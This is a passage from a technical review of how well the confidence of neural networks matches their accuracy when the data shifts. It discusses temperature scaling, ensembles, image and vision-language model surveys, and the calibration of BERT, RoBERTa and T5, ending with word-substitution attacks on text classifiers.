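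| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Every method got worse as severity increased. The differences between methods are small on the mildly damaged sets and large on the badly damaged ones, where ensembles are clearly best. Temperature scaling helps throughout, but its benefit shrinks. On CIFAR-10 it cuts the median ECE by about 61% and the upper quartile by about 38%. On ImageNet the cuts are 29% and 21%. (The sets at a given quartile may differ from one method to another, so these percentages describe the whole collection rather than any particular corruption.)

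On ImageNet, dropout's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the plain network's did, with a median ECE less than half as high. But its probabilities were worse overall by the Brier score, with a median of 0.754 against 0.733. Ensembles did best on both measures, with a median Brier score of 0.667.

Ovadia and colleagues write that both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network on shifted images, but in their ImageNet results last-layer dropout did much better than the plain network and about as well as temperature scaling. They report no ImageNet results for SVI because it was difficult to get working on a dataset of that size. To use SVI on CIFAR-10, they also had to change the network, including removing batch normalisation. Guo and colleagues had found that networks with batch normalisation tend to be worse calibrated, so some of SVI's advantage over the plain network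 may come from removing it.

### What the ensemble adds

Averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence where they disagree. Suppose three networks each assign a probability of 0.9 to one animal and 0.05 to each of two others. If all three predict "cat", the average for "cat" is 0.9. If one of them predicts "dog" instead, the average for "cat" drops to 0.62, and if each predicts a different animal, every class averages 0.33. Networks trained from different starting points learn slightly different features, and damage to an image can affect them differently. An ensemble's confidence can therefore fall on unfamiliar images even when each member stays confident.

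An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as a single network, which might have explained the result. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, so these networks were still smaller than the ten-member ensemble, but they were close in size to an ensemble of five, which was enough for most of the gain. In tests with Gaussian blur, larger ensembles of up to 50 members added a little more.

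The study also tested inputs from outside the known classes. Most methods gave confident answers when the digit classifier received images from Not-MNIST, a set of letters. When CIFAR-10 networks received images of house numbers, temperature scaling spread the probabilities most evenly over the classes, which is the desired behaviour. A test on bacterial DNA mixed ten known classes with 60 unknown ones. Ensembles again did best, but among predictions with at least 0.9 confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

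### The advertising data

Temperature scaling worsened calibration under shift on a dataset of online advertisements from Criteo, where the task is to predict whether a user will click. Each of the 37 million examples has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and about a quarter of the examples are clicks. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing each categorical value with a random one at a set probability, which they raised in steps. This roughly imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time.

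| Method | ECE: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.391 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.373 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.366 |

Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and was worse than the plain network at every quartile. Ensembles did not improve ECE either. They had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, mainly because the reliability part of their score stayed lower than that of the other methods. Dropout overtook them once more than 60% of the categorical values were random. None of the scores is good. A model that always predicted a 25% chance of a click would have a Brier score of about 0.375 on this scale, slightly better than the plain network's median.

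Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the plain network at every quartile on both photograph datasets. Snoek and Nado's statement that it "often made things worse on shifted data" is true of the advertising data but too strong for the photographs.

### Why a clean-data temperature fails

Temperature scaling applies one fixed rule for turning logits into confidence, and the developer fits that rule to the network's results on clean data. Take the earlier example, in which a network produces logits of 3, 1 and 0, its top class is right 63% of the time, and a temperature of 2 gives a matching confidence of 0.63. Now suppose blurred images produce the same logits, but the network is right about them less often:

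| Images | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 | Temperature that would match the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63% | 0.84 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Blurred | 45% | 0.84 | 0.63 | 5 |
| Heavily blurred | 39% | 0.84 | 0.63 | 10 |

The confidence stays at 0.63 because the formula does not depend on accuracy. The right temperature depends on the severity, which the developer did not know when fitting the temperature. The old temperature still reduces the overconfidence on the blurred images from 0.39 to 0.18, but a large error remains. The results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show the same pattern.

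The temperature would keep working if the logits shrank in step with accuracy. If blur reduced them to 1.2, 0.4 and 0, dividing by 2 would give the correct confidence of 0.45. Real networks become less confident on damaged images, but usually by too little. This problem can occur even under covariate shift, where the right answer for each image stays the same. The temperature depends on how often the network is right across all the images that produce given logits, and blurring the images can change that frequency.

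Temperature scaling can also shift confidence in the wrong direction. If the network's top class had a confidence of 0.84 but were right 90% of the time on clean images, the network would be underconfident, and a fitted temperature of about 0.8 would raise its confidence to 0.90. The same temperature would add to its overconfidence on blurred images, where its accuracy is 45%. Something like this may have happened with the advertising data. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that tuning the temperature on clean ImageNet worsened a ResNet's results on ImageNet-C but improved those of ensembles with more than three members. The ensembles' tuned temperatures were below 1, which suggests that averaging had left them underconfident even on damaged images.

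If the mismatch between held-out and test data is the cause, a temperature fitted on suitably corrupted images should work better. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) tests this by corrupting labelled images at several intensities, choosing the version whose confidences are distributed most like those on the test images, and fitting the temperature on that version. The chosen corruption need not match the one in the test images. In one example, pixelated images stood in for elastically stretched ones. The paper reports that ordinary temperature scaling then gives reliable confidence, so the choice of fitting data seems to matter more than the limits of using a single temperature. But the method relies on confidence changing with the images. If accuracy fell while the confidences stayed the same, it would select images that were too clean.

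Recent experiments also show that temperature scaling, the standard method, can calibrate poorly on corrupted images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images with cloud cover at severity 3. For models pretrained on satellite data, average ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after; for general-purpose models, it rose from 0.241 to 0.251. On CIFAR-100-C, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that temperature scaling often improved on the uncorrected network but performed much worse under severe corruption, especially noise.

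### Old networks and artificial damage

The networks in the 2019 study were small by current standards, and its rankings of methods may not hold for other networks. The rankings already differed between MNIST and the photographs. Calibration error also rises with severity in some newer networks. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), the ECE of a single pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet-C rose from about 4% to 10%.

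The mix of damage is artificial too. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a classifier's corruption robustness as its average accuracy over corruptions,

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

where f is the classifier, x an image, y its label and c a corruption drawn at its real-world frequency. Nobody knows those frequencies for a given application, so the benchmark weights its corruptions equally. The quartiles from Ovadia and colleagues depend on a similar choice. An upper-quartile ECE of 0.288 does not mean that a deployed network has a one-in-four chance of meeting conditions that bad. A traffic camera may see fog every week and frosted glass never.

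Even severe ImageNet-C corruptions may be familiar to models trained on web images. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression. They built a replacement for ImageNet-C with six stranger distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures and bent vertical strips. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION was farther from the new set (about 70) than from ImageNet-C (about 40). Models that scored almost equally well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C differed widely on the new images. These results concern accuracy, but they also affect how to interpret calibration results. A web-trained model with a low ECE on blurred photographs may have seen many such photographs in training, and the test would then be weak evidence about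 its confidence on images that are new to it.

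## Surveys of many image models under synthetic and natural shift

The 2019 corruption experiments compared several ways of producing confidence on a few networks that the researchers had trained themselves. A survey takes many models as released and runs them on the same clean, corrupted and newly collected images. This covers far more designs than one team could train. However, released models differ in many ways at once, including architecture, training data and length of training. A survey can therefore show that one kind of model tends to be better calibrated than another, but not which difference is the cause.

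### Test sets of natural shift

Unlike the corrupted sets, natural-shift test sets contain new pictures of ImageNet's classes. Four are in common use:

- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs. Its makers followed ImageNet's original labelling procedure closely, so the shift is mild.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as cartoons, drawings and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch has sketches of ImageNet classes.
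- ImageNet-A has 7,500 images from 200 classes, which its makers selected to defeat a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

The selection makes ImageNet-A a biased test. The ResNet-50 used to select the images must have very low accuracy on them, so its ECE there will be close to its mean confidence, however well calibrated it is on other data. Networks of similar design probably share many of its mistakes, but very different networks may not.

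ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A also each contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers usually discard the logits of the missing classes before applying the softmax, which raises the probability of every remaining class, so confidence on these two sets is not directly comparable with confidence on the full ImageNet.

### The 2021 survey

Minderer and colleagues evaluated 180 models from 16 families on 79 test sets: ImageNet itself, 75 corrupted versions of it, and ImageNet-V2, -R and -A. A family is one design in several sizes. Most earlier image networks were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns. The Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, two of the newest families, work differently. ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them with an architecture borrowed from language models, while MLP-Mixer uses only simple fully connected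 layers.

Minderer and colleagues found no general trend for calibration to get worse as networks become more accurate, contrary to what the 2017 results had suggested. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT, a convolutional family based on ResNet, were both accurate and well calibrated on clean images. Corruption raised ECE in nearly every family, but ECE rose more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the others.

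Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images. For example, a large ViT had an ECE of 0.017 and an error rate of 0.118, compared with 0.010 and 0.194 for a small one. Under heavy corruption, larger models instead had lower ECE in most model families, and this was clearest after temperature scaling.

The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. For a small BiT network, ECE on clean images after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. For a larger one it was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, with no steady trend. Longer pretraining, however, made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

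Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture plays a major part in the gaps between families, since neither size nor pretraining could account for them. This conclusion is tentative because the families also differ in training details that the survey mostly did not vary.

Good results on clean images generally carried over to natural shift. Models that no other model beat on both accuracy and ECE on ImageNet usually kept that position on ImageNet-V2, -R and -A.

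Within a model family, accuracy usually mattered more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues simulated a system that refers low-confidence cases to a person, with a fixed penalty for each referral, and compared a large BiT network with a small one. The large network's error rate was 0.08 lower than the small network's, and its ECE was 0.009 higher. The large network had a lower total penalty at any referral rate up to 70%.

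ECE differences as small as 0.009 are also unreliable. After temperature scaling, more accurate BiT networks had either higher or lower ECE depending on the number of bins. The differences between model families are more reliable, because the Brier score and log-likelihood showed broadly the same pattern.

### Newer models and underconfidence

Hekler and colleagues tested six ImageNet models on 97 shifted test sets: 19 corruptions at five severities each, plus ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. The three older models were ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT and Swin. The three newer ones were ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and the transformers BEiT and EVA.

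On clean images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. The newer models' calibration error came from underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern when they used more bins or other calibration measures.

The newer models did better under shift. On ImageNet-V2, their ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on clean images, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. On corrupted images, the newer models' ECE fell as severity rose, even though their accuracy also fell. On ImageNet-A, their ECE stayed fairly stable, while the older models' ECE rose sharply. For the ResNet-50, part of that rise comes from how the images were chosen.

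A model can show this pattern simply because it starts out underconfident. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so the gap between the two widens if the model is already overconfident. If the model is underconfident, the gap first narrows, and the model becomes overconfident only under a larger shift.

Suppose a two-class network gives every image in a test set the same confidence, so that its ECE is just the size of the gap:

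| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Confidence after temperature scaling | Gap after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Mild shift | 0.72 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.78 | +0.06 |
| Severe shift | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.65 | +0.10 |

Before temperature scaling, ECE is lower on both shifted sets than on the clean one, although the network's confidence is no better an indicator of its errors. A temperature of about 0.67 corrects calibration on the clean set by raising confidence. This also removes the underconfidence that was offsetting the effect of the shift, so ECE under severe shift rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

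EVA behaved similarly. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and raised it even on ImageNet-V2. Temperature scaling helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A. It helped ResNet-50 and ViT on both sets, as expected for models that were initially overconfident.

The newer models' initial underconfidence probably does not fully explain their lower ECE under shift. Hekler and colleagues report that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy less in the newer models than in the older ones. The newer models also still had lower ECE under severe shift after recalibration on clean images. Their confidence therefore seems to follow changes in accuracy more closely.

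### Whether training recipes explain the disagreement

Hekler and colleagues say their results contradict the 2021 survey, but that survey did not include the newer models they tested. In the survey, Minderer and colleagues did find similar behavior in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, whose models were underconfident on clean images and could become better calibrated under corruption. After temperature scaling, the ECE of these models rose with corruption severity, as it did in other families.

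EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was also the only family in the comparison trained with label smoothing. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the true class to 1. Label smoothing lowers this target slightly, for example to 0.9, and divides the remainder among the other classes. This can reduce overfitting and improve accuracy, but it also makes the network less confident.

To test the effect of label smoothing, Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of it and ran them on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, networks with some smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the network without smoothing was best at every severity. ResNets behaved similarly. Smoothing had lowered confidence by an amount that happened to suit certain levels of shift, but it had not made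 confidence a better guide to accuracy. Because this experiment varied only the amount of smoothing, it is evidence of cause, unlike the comparisons between released models.

Label smoothing could explain much of the newer models' underconfidence, but nobody has shown that it does. Hekler and colleagues do not report whether the developers of their six models used it. They list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation (altering training images at random) and regularisation as possible causes, and say that separating them would take large-scale training experiments. Their survey includes only one trained copy of each design, so its results cannot be used to separate the effect of a design from the effect of how it was trained.

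Temperature scaling removes much of the disagreement about clean images. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. After scaling, ConvNeXt, the more accurate model, was also better calibrated, which fits the 2021 finding that accuracy and calibration can improve together.

### CLIP and similar models

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the web. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. CLIP can do this without training on labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification.

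The first studies of CLIP's calibration disagreed. Minderer and colleagues found that it was well calibrated for its accuracy. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, found it miscalibrated. However, they also found that a single temperature for each CLIP model worked across datasets and prompts.

Training data may account for the difference. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 models trained without captions. It notes that the earlier favourable results came mainly from models trained on WIT, the dataset used to train the original CLIP. Models trained on LAION-80M, a different set of web images, were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models.

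Zero-shot CLIP models had a clearer advantage after temperature scaling. Tu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on half of ImageNet's validation images, then tested the models on the other half and on shifted sets. The zero-shot CLIP models were now better calibrated than the others on both. On ImageNet-A, temperature scaling lowered ECE for CLIP models but not for the others.

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, extended the comparison to 35 vision-language models, tested on clean ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. After temperature scaling, average ECE was 0.05 for these models and 0.15 for ImageNet models. Even a temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has different classes, lowered ECE on ImageNet-R. Fitting the temperature on about 40 to 50 labelled images gave nearly the full benefit.

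These results contrast with the failures of clean-data temperatures in other networks. One possible reason is that clean ImageNet is a special case for a network trained on it but not for zero-shot CLIP, so the temperature that suits CLIP on ImageNet may also suit it on other images. Another is that CLIP's web training data may contain many drawings and sketches, which would make ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch less of a shift for it.

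Calibration can still fail badly on hard images. In *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), a zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder had an ECE of 0.030 on ImageNet-V2, 0.010 on ImageNet-R and 0.031 on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-A, its ECE was 0.212 and its accuracy only 22%. ImageNet-A was built to defeat a similar network, which may explain part of this result.

Adapting CLIP to a task tends to make its calibration worse. In the larger survey, Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ImageNet raised both accuracy and calibration error on every test set. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) reports that three lighter methods also worsened calibration under shift: adding small trainable layers, learning a prompt from a few examples, and tuning the prompt on test images. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested five methods that adapt CLIP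 while it is in use. For each method, it obtained the lowest ECE by spreading the adapted model's probabilities back out towards those of the original CLIP, which suggests that these methods make CLIP too confident.

Temperature scaling may work less well for models trained with a different objective. SigLIP is trained to score each image-text pair separately, whereas CLIP is trained with a softmax in which the candidate texts compete. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of recognising everyday postures, found that a shared temperature left SigLIP worse calibrated than two CLIP-type models. It attributes this to the lack of competition between classes in SigLIP's training.

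### Medical and satellite images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT for four medical tasks: identifying cancer in breast ultrasounds, pneumonia in chest X-rays, retinal disease in eye scans, and seven kinds of skin lesion. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four tasks, so the advantage that the 2021 survey found for non-convolutional models on ImageNet did not extend to these images.

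Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because the networks detect local patterns and the images follow a standard format, but they did not test this explanation. The breast collection has only 780 images, compared with 109,309 in the retinal collection, so a small difference in ECE on the breast images could easily be due to chance.

Hekler and colleagues then applied 15 kinds of artificial corruption to the skin images, including black corners and printed characters like those in real clinical images. This time ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, though ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE. Since ConvNeXt and BEiT had behaved differently on ImageNet, the researchers conclude that the two models' robustness there came from training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than from architecture.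 Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning removed the models' initial underconfidence.

*Beyond Accuracy*, an August 2026 study of satellite images, compared 16 pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each encoder's features without changing the encoder. Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and general-purpose encoders had similar clean accuracy (0.847 and 0.839) and ECE (0.034 and 0.038). Under synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, the satellite-pretrained group had higher average ECE at every severity because its models were more overconfident. Temperature scaling did not help, as the earlier cloud results showed.

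Clean calibration was a poor guide to calibration under shift in this study, contrary to the 2021 survey. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings (1 if they are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated), was 0.07 between the encoders' ECE rankings on clean images and under cloud at severity 3. The corresponding τ for accuracy was 0.39. Some of the disagreement between the ECE rankings may be noise in the clean ranking. Average clean ECE was below 0.04, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, so chance could easily change the order of the encoders.

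The study also looked for a mechanism. When images were damaged, the features of satellite-pretrained encoders changed less, and their confidence was less closely related to the size of the change. For these encoders, 14% of test images had unusually large feature changes and a wrong prediction with confidence above 0.9, compared with 6% for general-purpose encoders. If a classifier's features hardly change, its confidence is unlikely to fall much. However, the Panopticon encoder had stable features and was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and augmentation, so the study treats this mechanism as a hypothesis.

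Other remedies had limited success. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty over many possible classifiers, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Deep ensembles helped somewhat at severity 3, but for one encoder they made calibration worse at severity 5. Referring the least confident 10% of cases to a person became almost useless as damage increased, because many errors had high confidence. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%.

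None of these surveys measured a system in everyday use. The clouds and clinical artefacts were synthetic, and even the natural-shift sets were assembled for testing. Papers on satellite imaging, where real clouds and ageing sensors are routine, rarely report calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* audited 152 papers presenting models for satellite and aerial images and found that none reported a calibration measure.

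## Experiments on text classifiers

A text classifier faces distribution shift when its inputs change in topic, source or style, or when the task gets harder. For example, a model trained on questions from one website may have to classify tweets, and one trained on easy exam questions may be given hard ones. Experimenters usually train a model on one dataset and test it on another with the same labels. Several things then change at once, as they do between ImageNet photographs and sketches, and the shift has no graded levels of severity. The labels may also mean slightly different things if the makers of the two datasets assigned them differently.

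### Posts from unknown newsgroups

For the text experiment in their 2019 comparison of methods, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. They trained it on posts from the even-numbered groups in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups, and it classified 95.5% of test posts from those groups correctly. They used posts from the odd-numbered groups as "shifted" text and passages from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a general corpus, as completely different text.

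The word "shifted" is misleading here. The network had no output for the odd-numbered groups, so every prediction it made on those posts was wrong. The paper's own definition of shift requires the true class to be one of the model's output classes, so these posts are OOD inputs. The experiment therefore tests whether confidence drops on unfamiliar topics, not whether it matches accuracy.

Deep ensembles were the only method whose probabilities were consistently more spread out on the odd-numbered groups than on the familiar ones. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty there. Ovadia and colleagues also mixed familiar and unfamiliar texts and measured accuracy on the predictions above each confidence threshold. If half the texts in the mix are unfamiliar, overall accuracy cannot exceed 50%, so a method scores well only if it assigns them low confidence. Ensembles did this best. The two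 last-layer methods did worse than the plain network because they made more errors at high confidence.

### BERT and RoBERTa in 2020

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, ran a test in which the new texts did have right answers. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with 110 million parameters each. Both models had already learned from large collections of unlabelled text (pretraining), and Desai and Durrett trained them further on labelled examples of each task (fine-tuning). They used three pairs of datasets:

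- Natural language inference: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? The models trained on SNLI and faced MNLI, which covers several other genres.
- Paraphrase detection: do two sentences mean the same? The models trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora and faced pairs of tweets from TwitterPPDB.
- Commonsense reasoning: which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible? The models trained on SWAG and faced HellaSWAG, a version built to be hard for pretrained models.

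The table gives their results in percent, averaged over five runs. "Source" is the dataset the model trained on and "target" is the new one.

| Source and target | Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Source ECE | Target ECE | Target ECE, temperature scaling | Target ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| SNLI, MNLI | RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
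| Quora, Twitter | BERT | 90.3 | 87.6 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Quora, Twitter | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 86.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | BERT | 79.4 | 34.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | RoBERTa | 82.5 | 41.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 |

Desai and Durrett concluded that pretrained models are well calibrated on familiar data and better calibrated than older networks on new data. The second claim holds for HellaSWAG, where a small network without pretraining had an ECE of 40.4%, but not for the tweets, where ESIM, which also had no pretraining, had an ECE of 8.4%, slightly lower than BERT's and RoBERTa's.

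The size of the accuracy loss was a poor guide to the calibration error. RoBERTa's accuracy halved between SWAG and HellaSWAG, but its ECEs imply that its mean confidence also fell, by at least 27 percentage points. Between the Quora questions and the tweets, its accuracy fell by only four points. If overconfidence explains all of the calibration error on the tweets, its mean confidence there was about 96%, compared with at most 93% on the Quora questions. Some of its confident predictions on the tweets may have been counted as errors only because of the labels, since Desai and Durrett describe two tweets as counting as paraphrases if they share a link, a looser standard than having the same meaning.

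They fitted each temperature on source data. This reduced source ECE to about 1% or less in every case, but helped much less on the tweets and HellaSWAG. The temperatures the paper lists for RoBERTa on these target datasets are 2.79 and 2.77, compared with 1.39 and 1.10 on the corresponding sources, so the fitted temperatures did not correct most of the overconfidence. One of BERT's figures is doubtful. Its listed temperature for SWAG is 0.99, which changes any confidence by less than one percentage point, yet the paper reports that its SWAG ECE fell from 2.49% to 0.85%.

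Label smoothing helped most on HellaSWAG, but it raised RoBERTa's ECE on the source datasets to between 6% and 9%. The smoothed models were presumably underconfident on familiar text, and a severe shift offset this, as it did for the underconfident image models.

### What fine-tuning does to confidence

*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) compared a fine-tuned BERT with an older convolutional text classifier and reported that fine-tuning can make miscalibration worse. It attributed this to the large number of parameters and the small amount of labelled data, which let a model fit its training labels almost perfectly.

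*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) examined RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained model was fairly well calibrated at filling in missing words, the task it had been trained on. Its ECE on seven text collections was between 2.7% and 7.5% with 15% of the words hidden, and between 4.3% and 10.1% with half of them hidden.

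He and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the Quora questions and gave it encyclopedia passages, which contain no pair of questions to compare. Throughout training, its average confidence was higher on these passages than on the Quora questions or the tweets, and reached nearly 100% after three passes through the training data. They attribute this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which fine-tuning overwrites what a model learned in pretraining. The model's internal representations of passages from different sources were distinct before fine-tuning but hard to tell apart afterwards.

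If forgetting is the cause, methods that keep a model close to its pretrained state should help. The results support this only in part:

| Fine-tuning method | ECE on MNLI | ECE on tweets | ECE on HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights change | 4.1 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Adapters: small added layers, original weights fixed | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| LoRA: small added matrices, original weights fixed | 1.7 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
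| Task training combined with filling in words from pretraining text | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 |

Keeping the original weights fixed hardly helped on the tweets, and adapters made calibration worse on HellaSWAG. LoRA also lowered accuracy on SWAG by four points and raised ECE there from 1.4% to 5.1%. The combined method did much better on the tweets, but it also trained the model to match the original RoBERTa's word predictions and penalised large internal features, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pretraining text.

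In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tracked confidence during fine-tuning and found that it kept rising on both right and wrong answers. Early in training, accuracy rose too, and ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Once accuracy levelled off, confidence kept rising and ECE grew. Guo and colleagues had described the same process in image networks in 2017.

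Their results for T5, another pretrained model, cover a wider range of shifts than Desai and Durrett's. All figures are in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | MNLI | 86.5 | 94.9 | 8.4 | 84.1 |
| MNLI | HANS | 55.1 | 92.4 | 37.3 | 90.3 |
| MNLI | ANLI | 31.3 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 86.4 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | Amazon | 91.0 | 95.7 | 4.9 | 82.1 |
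| Amazon | SST-5 | 69.7 | 82.8 | 13.5 | 71.7 |
| Amazon | SemEval | 55.0 | 76.8 | 21.8 | 69.9 |
| Civil (hateful comments) | Civil | 86.1 | 94.2 | 7.7 | 82.1 |
| Civil | Hate Speech | 75.5 | 92.5 | 17.2 | 87.7 |
| Civil | Implicit Hate | 60.6 | 89.7 | 28.8 | 87.0 |

On ANLI, the model was slightly more confident when it was wrong (86.4%) than when it was right (83.8%), so its confidence did not help identify errors. A temperature fitted on MNLI reduced ECE on ANLI only from 54.3% to 44.2%. ANLI is an extreme test because people wrote its examples to fool language models, so low accuracy on it partly reflects how the examples were chosen, as with ImageNet-A.

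Chen and colleagues also dispute the claim that these models are calibrated on familiar data. They argue that a low ECE there means only that a model is right about 90% of the time and highly confident about nearly everything. The last column supports this view, since wrong answers had an average confidence above 80% even on familiar text. They add that calibration does not always get worse on new data, and that it improves when the source dataset is harder than the target and the model does better on the target.

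On the Amazon reviews, training a separate model to predict whether T5's answers were correct made right and wrong answers much easier to separate. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 82% to 3%, while confidence in right answers fell from 97% to 77%. ECE did not reflect this improvement and rose from 4.9% to 20.7%. The separate model had learned from Amazon examples, and on ANLI a model of the same kind still gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones (45% against 34%).

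### Word-substitution attacks

FGSM and PGD, the usual gradient attacks on images, make tiny changes to pixel values. Words are discrete and cannot be changed by tiny amounts, so most attacks on text classifiers search through possible substitutions. A typical attack estimates how much each word influences the prediction, for example by deleting it and measuring how far the predicted class's probability drops. It then tries replacements with similar meanings, starting with the most influential word, and keeps those that lower the probability further. It stops when the prediction changes or no replacements are left to try. Other attacks misspell words instead of replacing them.

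The perturbation budget is also harder to define for text than for images. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is difficult to measure whether a reader would notice a change to a text, so attackers limit a substitute measure of distance.

If an attack stops at the first changed prediction, the confidence measured on its texts will tend to be lower than the model can reach when deliberately misled. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.97 probability of being positive, and successive substitutions lower this to 0.88, 0.63 and 0.44. The attack stops there, with a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.56. Further substitutions might have produced the same wrong answer at 0.90.

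Even so, measured confidence on attacked texts is high. Raina and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. The model classified 89.0% of the original reviews correctly, with a mean confidence of 97.1%. The PWWS attack, which replaces words, cut accuracy to 20.4%, but mean confidence was still 86.0%. If both figures cover the same texts, ECE on the attacked reviews was at least 65.6%.

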